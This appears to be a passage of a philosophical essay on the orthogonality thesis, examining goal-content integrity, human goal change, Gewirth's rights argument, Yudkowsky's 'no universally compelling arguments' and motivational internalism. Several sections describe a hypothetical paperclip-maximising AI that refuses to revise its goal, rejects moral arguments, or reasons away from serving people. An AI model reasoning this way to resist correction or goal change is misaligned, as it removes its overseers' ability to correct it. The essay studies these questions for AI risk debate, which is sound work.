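Häggström goes further and says he would be hard-pressed to name any aspect of intelligence that could not serve some goal, so he regards all intelligence as instrumental. He discusses Müller and Cannon's example of a vastly improved Go program which, on the view they criticise, could consider robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but could not consider the thought that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Häggström replies that considering a thought is different from accepting it. A superintelligence could consider anything that a human can, but its intelligence would lead it to reject the idea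 that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it would also reject the idea that keeping promises is better, other things being equal.

Müller and Cannon obviously do not mean "better" in that sense. Häggström therefore tries definitions that make no reference to Go, such as fewer violations of the Ten Commandments, or more pleasure minus suffering. The program could correctly work out that killing everyone would do badly on both counts and not care, because it wants to win at Go. (This would change if knowing a moral truth were enough to motivate an agent, which is a separate claim.)

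Dung makes the same point by separating the ability to reconsider a goal from a motive to change it. He accepts that a superintelligence would probably have the ability. Müller and Cannon list four possible objections to their argument: an intelligent agent might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able but unwilling to, reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They think the human record counts against all four. Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals and would act on whatever goals it ended up with. He is unsure how often it would reflect, and thinks this may depend on its design. He mainly disagrees with Müller and Cannon about whether it would revise its goals.

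### How a paperclip maker would decide whether to rewrite itself

The orthogonality thesis doesn't tell us whether an agent that questioned its goal would keep it. For that, Bostrom relies on his separate argument that starting goals tend to last, which he calls goal-content integrity. Suppose a paperclip maker can edit its own program, and something prompts it to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It might reason like this:

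1. It predicts what will happen if it keeps its goal. Its factories will run for another century and make a trillion paperclips.
2. It predicts what will happen if it rewrites itself. Its future self will want healthy wetlands, close the factories, and leave only the billion paperclips that already exist.
3. It compares the two futures by the goal it has while it is deciding, so it counts paperclips.
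4. A trillion is more than a billion, so it keeps its goal.

In general, an agent with goal G will adopt a new goal H only if

E[G | adopt H] > E[G | keep G]

where E[G | ...] is how well the agent expects G to turn out, averaged over the possible outcomes according to their probability. The value of wetlands appears on neither side. The machine may know everything about wetlands, and it may correctly predict that after the change it would be glad to have changed. Neither fact gives it more paperclips.

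Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might change its final goals anyway:

- **Signalling.** If other agents can see its goals, they may refuse to deal with it unless they can trust it. It might then adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them check that it has done so.
- **Other agents' preferences.** Others may care what its goals are, which can give it a reason to satisfy or frustrate them.
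- **Preferences about its own goals.** It may want to become an agent that is motivated by, for example, compassion.
- **Storage costs.** If part of a goal takes up a lot of memory and will hardly ever affect a decision, the agent may delete that part.

Häggström gives an example of how another agent's preferences can lead a machine to change its goal. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the machine refuses, the captor will smash it and then destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the machine obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips the size of Sweden's highest mountain. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that this might not work on an agent that follows functional decision theory, a controversial theory of rational choice that its advocates designed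 partly to resist blackmail.

None of these exceptions guarantees that the new goal is good. The captor could have demanded cruelty. An agent that wants to become compassionate already has a goal that favours kindness, and a goal of keeping promises can make an agent keep promises that hurt third parties. To save storage, a kind agent could even make itself worse by deleting a rule for protecting people in an emergency because the emergency was so unlikely.

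The argument also has a gap. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maker couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström answered that the final goal of a machine that did this was never simply to make paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is defending. Goal-content integrity shows that an agent will rarely choose to change its goal if it makes all its choices by that one fixed goal, but not that every intelligent agent makes its choices this way.

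### People do change their aims

Humans are the only generally intelligent agents we have been able to study at length, and they do not behave like the paperclip maker. Bostrom accepts that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and suggests that this may be because they don't know precisely what those goals are. His hardest case is someone who decides to have a child. They may not particularly like children but predict that they will come to love this one for its own sake. Judging only by what they value now, they would seem to have little reason to let their goals change in this way.

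Bostrom suggests that the future parent may already want to be the kind of person who cares about someone in this way. Or they may want the experience of being a parent, which includes the change of goal. This is plausible for parents, but the same explanation could fit any change in a person's final goals. If every such change proves that the person had a deeper goal all along, nothing people do could count as evidence against the theory.

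In one of his two replies to the human case, Dung suggests that a person's final goals are basic biological drives, which people do not revise. This is hard to accept if a final goal is whatever someone pursues for its own sake. Parents do not love their children as a means of getting food and oxygen, and hunger strikers put a cause ahead of eating.

His other reply is that AI may differ from humans in the relevant way. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect as much reward as possible, and something outside the system specifies what earns reward. Engineers can train systems to collect almost any kind of reward very well, however pointless. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because this earned points. Dung thinks the reward function determines the goal of such a system, at least if having a goal means showing a certain pattern of behavior. He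 leaves open whether every reward function could produce a full range of real-world abilities, and whether his reasoning applies to systems trained in other ways. This evidence also has a more basic limit, because a program that circles for points has never considered whether points matter, so it can't show what a machine that had considered this would do.

Häggström attributes people's flexibility about their goals to confusion. They lack a clear view of what they ultimately want, so they try out different aims and are easy for others to influence. He suggests that the closest human equivalent to the single-minded machine is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, thinks this kind of confusion explains some changes of goal. But he argues that people also change their goals because they have come to a different view of where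 value comes from, which looks more like insight than confusion.

Even if Totschnig is right about people, the human record supports step 3 much better than step 6, because people can question their goals, but some keep terrible ones after doing so. A commenter on the forum thread pointed out that Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and Adolf Hitler both had general intelligence and pursued their goals for years. Another imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who grow steadily more intelligent but never change sides, because their loyalties came from history rather than logic.

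### Agents whose goals are not fixed

The best case against stable goals starts from the fact that the paperclip maker's goal is less clear than it looks. Petersen asks whether staples count as paperclips, and whether a clip 20 nanometres long does. For humans, the most important question is whether something counts as a paperclip if nobody could ever use it, because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more "paperclips". If a paperclip has to be useful, the machine is much less threatening.

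Totschnig argues that more precise wording would not solve the problem. A machine could measure its paperclips in metres, but scientists define the metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in a tiny fraction of a second, and that definition depends on a theory of the world. If the theory turned out to be badly wrong, the machine would have to reinterpret its goal, just as we would if someone asked us to collect phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things. An agent that keeps learning about the world may therefore keep the words of its goal but end up doing something its designers never imagined.

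This weakens goal-content integrity, because the inequality above works only if the agent can score both futures. If the trillion paperclips would be useless, their score might be a trillion or zero, depending on what the goal means. The agent has to settle that meaning before it can use the goal to choose between the futures.

Bostrom replies that such an agent learns about its goal without changing it, an argument discussed in *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020). He imagines an AI whose goal is to realise the values he has written on a piece of paper in a sealed envelope. The AI may change its guesses about what the paper says as it learns more about Bostrom, but its goal is always to do what the paper says. Someone who thinks an agent's goals are stable can explain a lot of apparent goal revision this way.

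Petersen's earlier work describes the problem behind this reply, which he calls Hume's dilemma. If an agent corrects its final goal by some standard, that standard was its real final goal, but if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing. Petersen's solution is coherence, which means making one's beliefs and aims fit together while leaving all of them open to revision. When Scrooge comes to value warmth and company over money, we could say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it. But "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is hard to distinguish from acquiring a new goal.

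Petersen is persuasive about agents with vague or conflicting aims. Such an agent has no single goal that gives it a reason to reject every change, so the paperclip maker's reasoning does much less to keep its goals from changing. Petersen is less persuasive that they would change for the better. He cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible, but argues that coherence would produce ethical behavior when combined with certain beliefs that any superintelligence would have. In 2020 he called this work the best comfort he could offer in response to Bostrom, and said the comfort was "pretty cold".

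Totschnig also makes an argument that he considers incontrovertible. A general intelligence would understand that a goal gets its authority from some higher value, and that a goal without such a basis is "irrelevant and moot". It would therefore adopt only goals that it considered valid. But an agent can understand that a goal has no justification and still pursue it, just as a smoker can believe that nothing justifies the next cigarette and still want it badly.

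Even if Totschnig is right, benevolence does not follow. He concludes that there is no reason to fear a machine that relentlessly makes paperclips, but also no reason to hope for a superhuman machine that stays under our control. A machine that started with the goal of serving people could reason its way to a different goal.

Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an agent's goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals until it reaches a stable one. If the orthogonality thesis is right, most points are stable. At the other extreme, every agent ends up with the one true morality. There could also be a handful of stable goals, each with a region around it, and an agent that started in a region would settle on that region's goal. The designers would then have to choose a good starting point. A commenter on the forum thread added that an agent might stop changing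 for reasons unrelated to reflection, much as people get set in their ways.

Another commenter on the thread thinks that ethical reasoning weighs some desires against others and cannot create a desire from nothing. If you tell someone that it is ethical to buy bananas and paint them purple, they will keep asking why until you reach something they already care about. If this is right, a machine that wanted paperclips more than it cared about people might still decide in favour of people on reflection, but only if it had some concern for them to begin with, since otherwise it would have no conflict to reflect on.

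## The claim that some moral argument would persuade every rational mind

The commenter with the purple bananas assumed that a moral argument has to start from something the listener already cares about. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought he had an argument that did this for every agent. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that anyone who acts for any purpose must accept that everybody else has rights, or contradict themselves. If he was right, a paperclip maker already holds the premises of an argument against turning people into paperclips.

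A universally compelling argument is one that every possible mind would accept and act on. A mind could accept an argument without acting on it.

### From having a purpose to respecting everyone

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains his argument from the agent's own point of view. In outline, the agent reasons as follows:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. I regard this purpose as good, in the thin sense that I think it worth achieving. A burglar regards burglary as good in this sense.
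3. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and well-being to achieve it.
4. So I must have freedom and well-being.
5. So I have a right to them, and others ought not to take them away.
6. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
7. Every other agent has the same ground, so every agent has the same right.

Gewirth called the resulting rule the Principle of Generic Consistency, or PGC. It requires agents to respect the "generic rights" of their recipients, the people their actions affect, as well as their own. These are the rights to freedom and well-being. Freedom means controlling one's own behavior by unforced choice. Well-being starts with life, health and food, but it also includes not being robbed or lied to, and having education and income. The PGC also requires agents to help people who cannot secure these things for themselves, if they can do so without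 giving up anything comparable.

A machine that obeyed this rule would be fairly safe to live with. It might not be benevolent, because its only reason for sparing people could be to avoid contradicting itself, but most people would probably accept that.

The first four steps fit a paperclip maker well. It has a purpose, which it can achieve only if it keeps running and keeps control of its factories. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, points out that Gewirth's freedom and well-being are among the things Bostrom expects agents to want as means to almost any goal. The problem begins at step 5, which moves from "I need this" to "others owe it to me".

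### The step from a need to a right

In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth defends step 5 by supposing that an agent rejects it. The agent then denies that others ought to leave its freedom and well-being alone. It therefore has to accept that others may take them away, which means accepting that it may go without them. But at step 4, it held that it *must* have them. It can't consistently believe both, so it has to claim the right.

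This looks like a contradiction only if "must" and "may" appeal to the same standard. A chess player who must keep her queen to win can consistently accept that her opponent may capture it, because "must" is about what winning requires and "may" is about what the rules allow. The philosopher Martin Golding objected to Gewirth's argument on similar grounds. He thought the "must" expressed no norm, while the "may" expressed moral permission.

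Gewirth replied that "must" and "permissible" both rest on the agent's own needs. When the agent says "must", it is making a demand, and interference is not permissible by the standard of its needs. This restores the contradiction but leaves the right with very little force. By the standard of what helps a chess player win, her opponent ought to leave her queen alone. He can agree with that and still capture the queen, because he isn't trying to help her win.

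Gewirth accepts that the right is only prudential at step 5, meaning that it rests on the agent's own interests. He says it becomes moral at step 7, when the agent has to grant it to everyone. But extending a claim to more agents does not change what kind of claim it is, so step 7 shows only that interfering with any agent is wrong by the standard of that agent's needs. A paperclip maker can accept that dismantling hospitals is wrong by the standard of every human's needs and still do it to get steel.

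Golding also suggested that an amoralist, someone unmoved by morality, could avoid the contradiction by refusing to talk about rights, neither claiming a right nor denying having one. Gewirth had raised the same objection in his own book. He agrees that it would be conclusive if an agent could do without every kind of "ought", but he argues that no agent can. If something threatens the amoralist's life and only doing X will save it, the amoralist has to accept "I ought to do X". Gewirth then derives "I ought to be free to do X" and, from that, "Others ought not to stop me".

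The first "ought" is plausible, since any planner needs a way to mark the action its goals require. The last "ought" repeats the earlier jump. A chess player may conclude that she ought to castle without thinking that her opponent ought to let her.

In Gewirth's most appealing example, slaves claim a right to freedom that their masters don't recognize. The example answers Golding's suggestion that people can claim rights only under rules they have agreed on. But most of us side with the slaves because slavery wrongs them, not merely because freedom would serve their purposes. The example therefore seems convincing because we already accept that the slaves have a moral right to freedom, and Gewirth still has to establish that right.

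His defenders think that critics often misunderstand his argument. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* says that even philosophers as able as Alasdair MacIntyre and Bernard Williams misrepresented it. The book is about 380 pages long, which makes its argument easy to misrepresent.

### What a computer found

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, made it easier to see where the dispute lies. They translated Gewirth's argument into a formal language and checked it with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. An ordinary laptop can confirm the proof in under a second. They chose Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC) to demonstrate their method, and say they do not aim to defend his theory.

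The conclusion does follow, but only with premises that Gewirth's version lacked. One is a stronger form of the maxim "ought implies can", on which anything that ought to happen also ought to be possible. Another is that somebody is interfering with an outcome if and only if the outcome can no longer occur. Read literally, that premise would make someone responsible for every fatal illness, but this is probably a flaw in the wording that could be repaired.

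The most important premise is roughly that if an agent necessarily regards something as good, and that thing is possible, then it ought to come about. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe this as an instrumental obligation. But their logic doesn't mark whose goals the "ought" serves, and they later use the same "ought" to say that everybody else must not interfere.

This premise restates step 5 as an assumption. A paperclip maker necessarily values its own continued operation, but it need not conclude that its operation ought to continue in any sense that binds other agents, or that anyone else's should. The computer proof shows that an agent who grants the premise has to accept the PGC, but not that an intelligent agent has to grant the premise.

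### Kornai's plan for binding machines

Kornai called for a formal proof because he wanted to use it to make AI safe. He hopes to bind machines to an ethical principle "the same way" that mathematics prevents any machine, however clever and whatever its goals, from using a ruler and compass to draw a square with the same area as a given circle. If someone could show Gewirth's argument to be free of errors, he writes, it would "trump" the orthogonality thesis for any AI able to understand it. He would be content if machines did no harm, and isn't counting on them to work for humanity's benefit.

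One of Gewirth's critics complained that he reduced wickedness to a kind of intellectual incompetence. Kornai replies that this is the whole point, because it implies that more competent machines would be less wicked.

The comparison with geometry fails, however. A machine can't square the circle, whether or not it believes the theorem, because no such construction exists. But a machine that rejects the PGC can still kill people. Even a perfect proof of the PGC would protect people only once the machine accepted the proof and acted accordingly.

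Kornai acknowledges much of this problem. He observes that people live with contradictions all the time, confronting or suppressing the thought "I know I shouldn't, but" with every slice of cheesecake. He also worries that an AI might accept the principle but fail to recognize humans as agents, just as few people have qualms about poisoning termites.

Kornai proposes to remedy this with a second theorem, which nobody has proved. It would show that no system of reasoning can outdo its rivals unless it also proves the PGC, so machines that respect the principle would have an evolutionary advantage and could restrain the rest. He calls this part speculative. The result would be welcome, but it relies on competition between machines, and the need to restrain some of them implies that the argument alone would not persuade every mind.

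In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) still want to base an AI's ethics on its rationality. They argue that an AI's alignment with human values may fade as it develops, while its rationality can only increase. They say that much of their proposal is a research plan. One open problem is how to combine a theorem prover, which could derive the PGC, with the learned parts of the system, which would supply something like drives and instincts. Whether the machine acts on what it has proved will depend on which part controls the other.

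Kornai and colleagues don't expect an easy answer, so they propose testing different designs in a closed environment where the systems can only prove theorems. This is a sensible way to study the problem. But if some designers can give the theorem prover control over a system's behavior, others can give that control to its drives and build a machine that proves the PGC but doesn't act on it.

### Why be an agent?

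Gewirth tries to derive moral rules from what it is to be an agent. Philosophers call this approach constitutivism, because the rules are meant to be part of what constitutes agency, much as the rule that bishops move diagonally is part of chess. Enoch's objection in *Agency, shmagency* (2006) applies to the whole approach.

He imagines a "shmagent", a being like an agent except that it lacks whatever feature of agency generates the rules. When a constitutivist tells the shmagent that it is not really an agent, it can ask why it should want to be one. If the constitutivist answers with another rule of agency, the shmagent has no reason to care. If the constitutivist appeals to something other than agency, then agency was not the ultimate source of the rules' authority.

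Some constitutivists reply that agency is inescapable, because anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent, or weighs one, is already acting as an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) discusses this reply and argues that philosophers have considerably overestimated the force of Enoch's objection. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* rejects the demand for a reason to be an agent, arguing that agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if nobody has any further reason to be one. This seems right. A citizen can likewise have good reasons to obey a country's laws without having had any reason to be born there.

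But these replies concern whether the rules have authority, and so whether breaking them is a mistake. A shmagent could make that mistake indefinitely and still plan, buy steel and defend its factories, even after being told that it isn't a true agent. Whether an argument would persuade a machine depends on how the machine processes it.

### A machine that says no

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, starts from this point. His reasoning is roughly:

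1. A mind is a physical system, and what it does next depends on its present state and on what reaches it from outside.
2. When a mind accepts an argument, its acceptance is therefore some physical event.
3. For any system in which that event occurs, one can specify another system in which a different event occurs at the same point.
4. The second system hears the same argument and does not accept it.

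He pictures a mind with a transistor that outputs +3 volts when the mind agrees to an argument. An engineer could build an almost identical machine with a trapdoor under the transistor. At the crucial moment, a little gray man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts. For the argument to persuade this machine too, something that nobody built into it would have to appear and stop the man.

Yudkowsky thinks people believe in universally persuasive arguments because they picture a ghost in the machine that reads the program and can overrule it if it's unreasonable. But the program is the AI itself rather than advice given to it, and any part of the AI that reviews the rest was also made by its designers. He says that in 1996 he too hoped an AI left free of human control would become virtuous on its own.

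He also argues from the number of possible minds, a point he introduced in an earlier essay, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*. If we count only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, there are about 2^1,000,000,000,000 specifications, a number roughly 300 billion digits long. Each is a chance for the statement "all minds accept this argument" to be false. All human minds together fill a tiny dot in this space, and he suggests that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia.

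The proof depends on the gray man rather than the counting point, which is weak by itself. Many chances for a counterexample do not guarantee that there is one. For example, there are infinitely many multiples of four, and none of them is prime. Nearly all strings of a trillion bits probably don't describe a mind anyway. The number is more useful as a warning against assuming that a machine would do what we would do in its place, which is how Yudkowsky uses it in the earlier essay.

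A mind can hold contradictory beliefs, as Kornai's cheesecake eater does. This answers a follower of Gewirth who might object that a mind that rejects the PGC cannot exist because it contradicts itself.

It is less clear that such a mind could be highly intelligent. If a machine accepts every premise of a proof and every rule of inference but rejects the conclusion, the rejection will clash with its other beliefs. The machine might need more and more gray men to stop it from noticing the clash. If the conclusion is a theorem of arithmetic, errors could soon spread to everything the machine does with numbers.

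With a moral argument, the engineer can put the trapdoor somewhere less harmful. A universally compelling argument has to make a mind act as well as agree, so the engineer can leave all its beliefs alone and cut the connection between agreeing and acting. The machine then reasons about every subject, including ethics, as well as it did before, and continues to make paperclips. (Motivational internalists would deny that this is possible, but that is a separate claim.)

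### A goal that would not survive a conversation

If the orthogonality thesis is only about whether a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal at a given moment, it leaves open whether the agent would keep that goal. An optimist could accept the thesis and still expect bad goals not to last, because moral arguments would change them. For example, a highly intelligent agent that wanted only to make paperclips might hear why people matter and start running a hospital instead.

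Yudkowsky's argument concerns how minds respond to what they hear, so it rules out this optimistic picture as a claim about all possible minds. For any moral argument, there is a possible paperclip maker that hears it and keeps making paperclips. Goal-content integrity gives a paperclip maker a motive to refuse to change its goal, but that motive may not prevent persuasion, since people rarely choose to be persuaded and a machine might not choose it either. The machine with the gray man does not need a motive, because its construction determines how it will respond.

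The argument leaves a small gap. It shows that every argument fails on some mind, but it could be a different mind each time. Someone with a thousand moral arguments might still hope that, for any particular machine, at least one of them would work. Closing the gap requires a single mind that resists them all, and adding a separate trapdoor for every argument would be a clumsy way to build one.

The strong planner from the four-plan example is a better design. New information about steel or electricity, for example, can change its estimate of how many paperclips a plan will produce, and so change which plan it picks. But no information or argument, including an argument about what it should want, can make it choose plans by the column for people instead.

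### Mathematics has no universal arguments either

If Yudkowsky's argument works, it works for every subject. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, a 2013 forum post, applies it to modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from "if A then B" and A. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise asks Achilles to persuade someone who accepts the premises of a proof but not its conclusion. Achilles adds a premise saying that the conclusion follows from the others. The tortoise replies that someone might accept this premise too and still reject the conclusion, and the same problem arises with every premise Achilles adds.

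The post also describes minds that can't learn from experience the way we do. One of them expects an event to become less likely the more often it has happened. If someone asks why it keeps using a method that never works, it answers that the method has never worked before. Another believes that a monkey filled an urn with balls, choosing each one independently with a 1/4 chance of red. After seeing three red balls in a row, this mind still gives the next ball a 1/4 chance of being red, which is correct given its assumption. If it is completely certain of that assumption, no sequence of balls will change its mind.

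An argument can be sound even if some possible mind rejects it. Some possible creationist would never accept any evidence about the age of the Earth, but that doesn't mean the Earth has no particular age, and the same reasoning applies to ethics. The post was partly a response to someone who had heard people cite Yudkowsky's argument as a decisive refutation of moral realism. The argument doesn't refute moral realism. Yudkowsky concludes instead that agreement among all physically possible minds can't be what makes a claim valid or objective.

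We expect a capable machine to accept arithmetic, even though some possible mind would reject it. Likewise, the fact that some possible mind would reject a moral argument is no reason to expect capable machines to reject it.

A commenter on the post therefore distinguished arguments that would convince any mind at all from arguments that would convince any "sufficiently sane/intelligent mind". The commenter thought all such minds would eventually accept something close to relativity and quantum mechanics. Another commenter called this a dodge, because if "sane" just means "accepts the arguments that we think everyone should accept", it is trivial that all sane minds accept them. Yudkowsky had warned in the earlier essay against the similar move of saying that anything that disagrees with us is by definition not a mind.

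Under a third definition, which avoids the circularity, a mind is sane if it tends to draw true conclusions from many kinds of evidence. The claim that sane minds use modus ponens is then substantive, because we can check how well a mind performs without first asking whether it agrees with us about logic. A machine that rejected modus ponens could not find the faults in its own program, and a machine that expected every pattern to reverse could not run a steelworks.

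It is much harder to name something a machine would do worse because the PGC left it unmoved. It could predict events just as accurately, including which actions people will call wrong, and it might make more paperclips than a machine the PGC had moved. Some commenters say that Clippy, their name for the paperclip maker, knows what is moral and doesn't care. Another suggested that Clippy isn't sane because it fails to reach true conclusions about morality. That criticism would be fair if Clippy got the answers wrong, but, like Häggström's Go program, it could get them all right.

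Perhaps some moral argument is so closely tied to ordinary competence that no mind could reject it and remain a good planner. Gewirth tried to find one by starting from things that every planner has. If step 5 had followed by logic alone, rejecting it would have been the kind of error that capable minds are good at catching, though they would still have had to act on the result. Step 5 doesn't follow, but that doesn't show that every other argument would fail.

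Yudkowsky's gray man example doesn't settle this either, because a mind that rejected certain arguments might be too damaged to count as capable. His argument therefore refutes the claim that some moral argument would persuade every *possible* mind, but not the claim that one would persuade every *capable* mind. The stronger evidence against the second claim is that it is hard to name any skill a planner would lose by ignoring morality.

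Yudkowsky's argument is even less informative about the minds that people will build, because engineers do not choose designs by drawing a trillion random bits. He allows that some sequence of arguments might compel any "neurologically intact human", although his example is a joke. Humans are similar enough for this to be conceivable. If a few companies build most AIs by similar methods, those AIs may also be similar, and the same argument might persuade nearly all of them, whether or not it was a good one.

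*No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* concedes that the strangest minds it describes would be unlikely to evolve and probably wouldn't survive long as AIs. It adds that a mind could function well in the world even if no argument could persuade it on one particular question. An otherwise excellent machine that ignored every moral argument would be such a mind. How likely companies are to build one depends on how they train their machines.

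## The claim that moral facts motivate whoever knows them

Motivational internalists think that sincerely judging an act to be right includes having some motivation to do it, much as being a bachelor includes being unmarried. Suppose your neighbour says he ought to visit his sick mother, but he never goes, has no desire to go, and feels no guilt about staying at home. You would probably doubt that he meant it. Internalists would therefore deny that an engineer could make a machine ignore moral arguments by leaving its moral beliefs intact and removing all motivation to act on them.

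Together with two other views, internalism gives an argument that a superintelligence would be good:

1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants.
2. A superintelligence would know these moral truths.
3. Anyone who judges an act to be right has a motivation to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would have a motivation to do what is right.

Step 1 is moral realism, and step 2 relies on moral knowability, the view that a sufficiently capable inquirer could find out the moral truths. Step 3 is internalism, the view that moral facts motivate whoever knows them. Häggström set out these three conditions in 2019 and returned to them in his reply to Müller and Cannon, where he called their combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

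He calls knowability "cognitivism", which can cause confusion because philosophers normally use that word for the view that moral statements can be true or false (Lu 2026, *Meta-ethics and AI*). A statement can be true even if nobody could ever find that out, as with a statement about how many birds flew over Rome on the day Caesar died. So a person can be a cognitivist in the usual sense and still reject step 2.

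The philosopher John Danaher had already described a similar argument in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), under the name "motivating-belief objection". It assumes that greater intelligence brings more accurate beliefs of every kind, including moral ones. If accurate moral beliefs motivate, a more intelligent agent is more likely to act on them, and so less likely to have the goals they forbid. Danaher finds much of this sensible, but thinks the obvious weak point is the claim that beliefs motivate.

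In conversation, people usually put the argument more briefly, saying that a very intelligent AI would see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, so it would stop making paperclips.

### Why the orthogonality thesis is no answer by itself

Häggström needs a strong kind of internalism, one that compels an agent who knows the true morality to act on it. Suppose that this is correct, and that the true morality tells everyone to care about other people's welfare. Then take any highly intelligent agent. It knows that it ought to care about others, and knowing this makes it do so. The reasoning uses no fact about the agent except its intelligence, so it applies to every highly intelligent agent, and the necessity claim follows. (Strictly, an agent that helped people only because helping is right would care about rightness rather than about people, but the people would be no worse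 off.)

If these premises are true, the orthogonality thesis is false. Citing the thesis against the argument therefore begs the question, because it assumes that the argument's conclusion is wrong. Danaher also notes that Bostrom offers no formal argument for the thesis and mainly defends it against objections. The case for the thesis thus depends on answering objections like this one, so the thesis can't be used to dismiss them.

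The evidence for the thesis can count against a particular premise. AIXI, an ideal agent that exists only in mathematics, predicts its observations and rewards without judging anything to be right or wrong. If AIXI counts as highly intelligent, then high intelligence does not require moral knowledge, and step 2 is false as a claim about all possible agents. A defender could reply that AIXI is a formula rather than a mind, or that only agents that could exist in our world matter. Armstrong's arguments about buildable agents also give reason to doubt that the premises are all true, but they don't show which one is false.

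### Whether a superintelligence would know the moral truth

Moral realism doesn't imply that anyone could discover the moral truths. The usual argument for step 2 compares them to mathematical truths. A machine able to outwit humanity would know many truths about things it could not see or touch, such as the theorems of calculus, and moral truths might be truths of the same kind. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, humans and AI have "a decent chance" of agreeing about them, just as a human and an extraterrestrial who correctly prove a theorem reach the same result. She doesn't claim that they would certainly agree, because how anyone discovers moral truths is still an open question.

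The comparison of moral knowledge with mathematics and physics has a serious gap. A machine can check a proof line by line and compare a prediction in physics with a measurement, but it is much less clear what it would check its moral beliefs against. It could look for contradictions, but false moral beliefs can be perfectly consistent, as Gibbard's Caligula shows.

Lu is more hopeful. People from different cultures can reach similar ethical conclusions if they have the same evidence and test their judgments against reasons and counterexamples. If some moral claims are true for everyone, an AI capable of the same kind of reflection could reach some of them too. But humans start with a lot in common, including bodies that feel pain, so agreement among them is weak evidence about a mind whose initial goal is to make paperclips. Lu also points out that moral disagreement between humans and AI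 would not show that there is no moral truth, because either side could be badly mistaken.

Bostrom uses this gap when he suggests that a superb planner might lack whatever faculty is needed to fully comprehend moral facts. Danaher wonders what kind of intelligence this could be, since skill at means-ends reasoning would seem to include the ability to form accurate beliefs. He is right about beliefs that affect the machine's plans. A paperclip maker with false beliefs about steel will make fewer paperclips. But falsely believing that promises have no moral force won't by itself reduce its output, as long as it knows how people react when someone breaks a promise.

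A better reply to Bostrom starts from those reactions. People would fight a plan to turn them into paperclips, so a machine with such a plan has to predict what they will do, often in situations that nobody has faced before. What people do depends on their morals, so the machine has to learn about morality. If moral truths motivate whoever learns them, the machine will lose its harmful goal while preparing to carry it out. Such truths would then rule out every point on Bostrom's graph of intelligence and goals that combines great intelligence with a goal that harms people, which is a large part of the graph. The "more or less" in his thesis can't cover such a big exception, because these are the agents that people worry about.

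Bostrom's reply, as it stands, does not answer this rejoinder. He says only that his thesis could still be true if an agent could plan superbly without understanding the moral facts. He does not argue that an agent could do this, and the rejoinder gives a reason to think it couldn't, at least if its plans involved human beings.

However, the rejoinder fails because someone can know what people believe about morality without knowing which of those beliefs are true. A general who thinks omens are nonsense can still predict that a superstitious army will refuse to march after an eclipse, because she only needs to know what the soldiers believe. Similarly, a machine with no view about whether a plan is monstrous can still predict that people will call it monstrous and resist it.

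Even if human morals follow the moral truth so closely that learning the first amounts to learning the second, the machine could know which acts are wrong only as acts that "humans would call wrong", without judging any of them wrong itself. Internalism probably doesn't apply to this kind of knowledge, since it is about sincere moral judgments. The machine might also not need to predict people, either because it was so powerful that their resistance didn't matter or because they would notice its plan too late.

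So Bostrom's reply can be repaired, but only by adding the distinction between moral opinion and moral truth.

### Whether a belief can motivate on its own

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If you believe your kitchen is on fire, you run outside because you want to live. An arsonist with the same belief might stay to watch. If moral judgments are beliefs and Hume was right, a machine could believe that it ought to spare people and have no desire to do so.

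An example that Bostrom borrows from Yudkowsky shows why a Humean would distrust step 3, although Bostrom uses it to make a different point. Covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked whether a giant insect would find her attractive. He treated her attractiveness as a property that any creature would respond to, although it depended on what human beings are like. A Humean would say that people who expect moral facts to motivate every mind make the same mistake.

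Hume's theory puts the argument for a good superintelligence in a difficult position, because these three claims conflict, at least in their simplest forms:

- Moral judgments are beliefs.
- Moral judgments always motivate.
- Beliefs never motivate without a separate desire.

The argument requires moral judgments to be beliefs, because intelligence is supposed to make them accurate, and it also requires them to motivate. It therefore has to reject Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate without desires. Humeans who think moral judgments are beliefs will deny that they always motivate, and so reject step 3. If they accept that moral judgments always motivate, they have to say that these judgments are at least partly desires, in which case better reasoning may not be enough to produce them. On that view, a machine that cared only about paperclips could learn every fact about human suffering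 and still not judge that suffering was wrong, because it would lack the desire that such a judgment includes.

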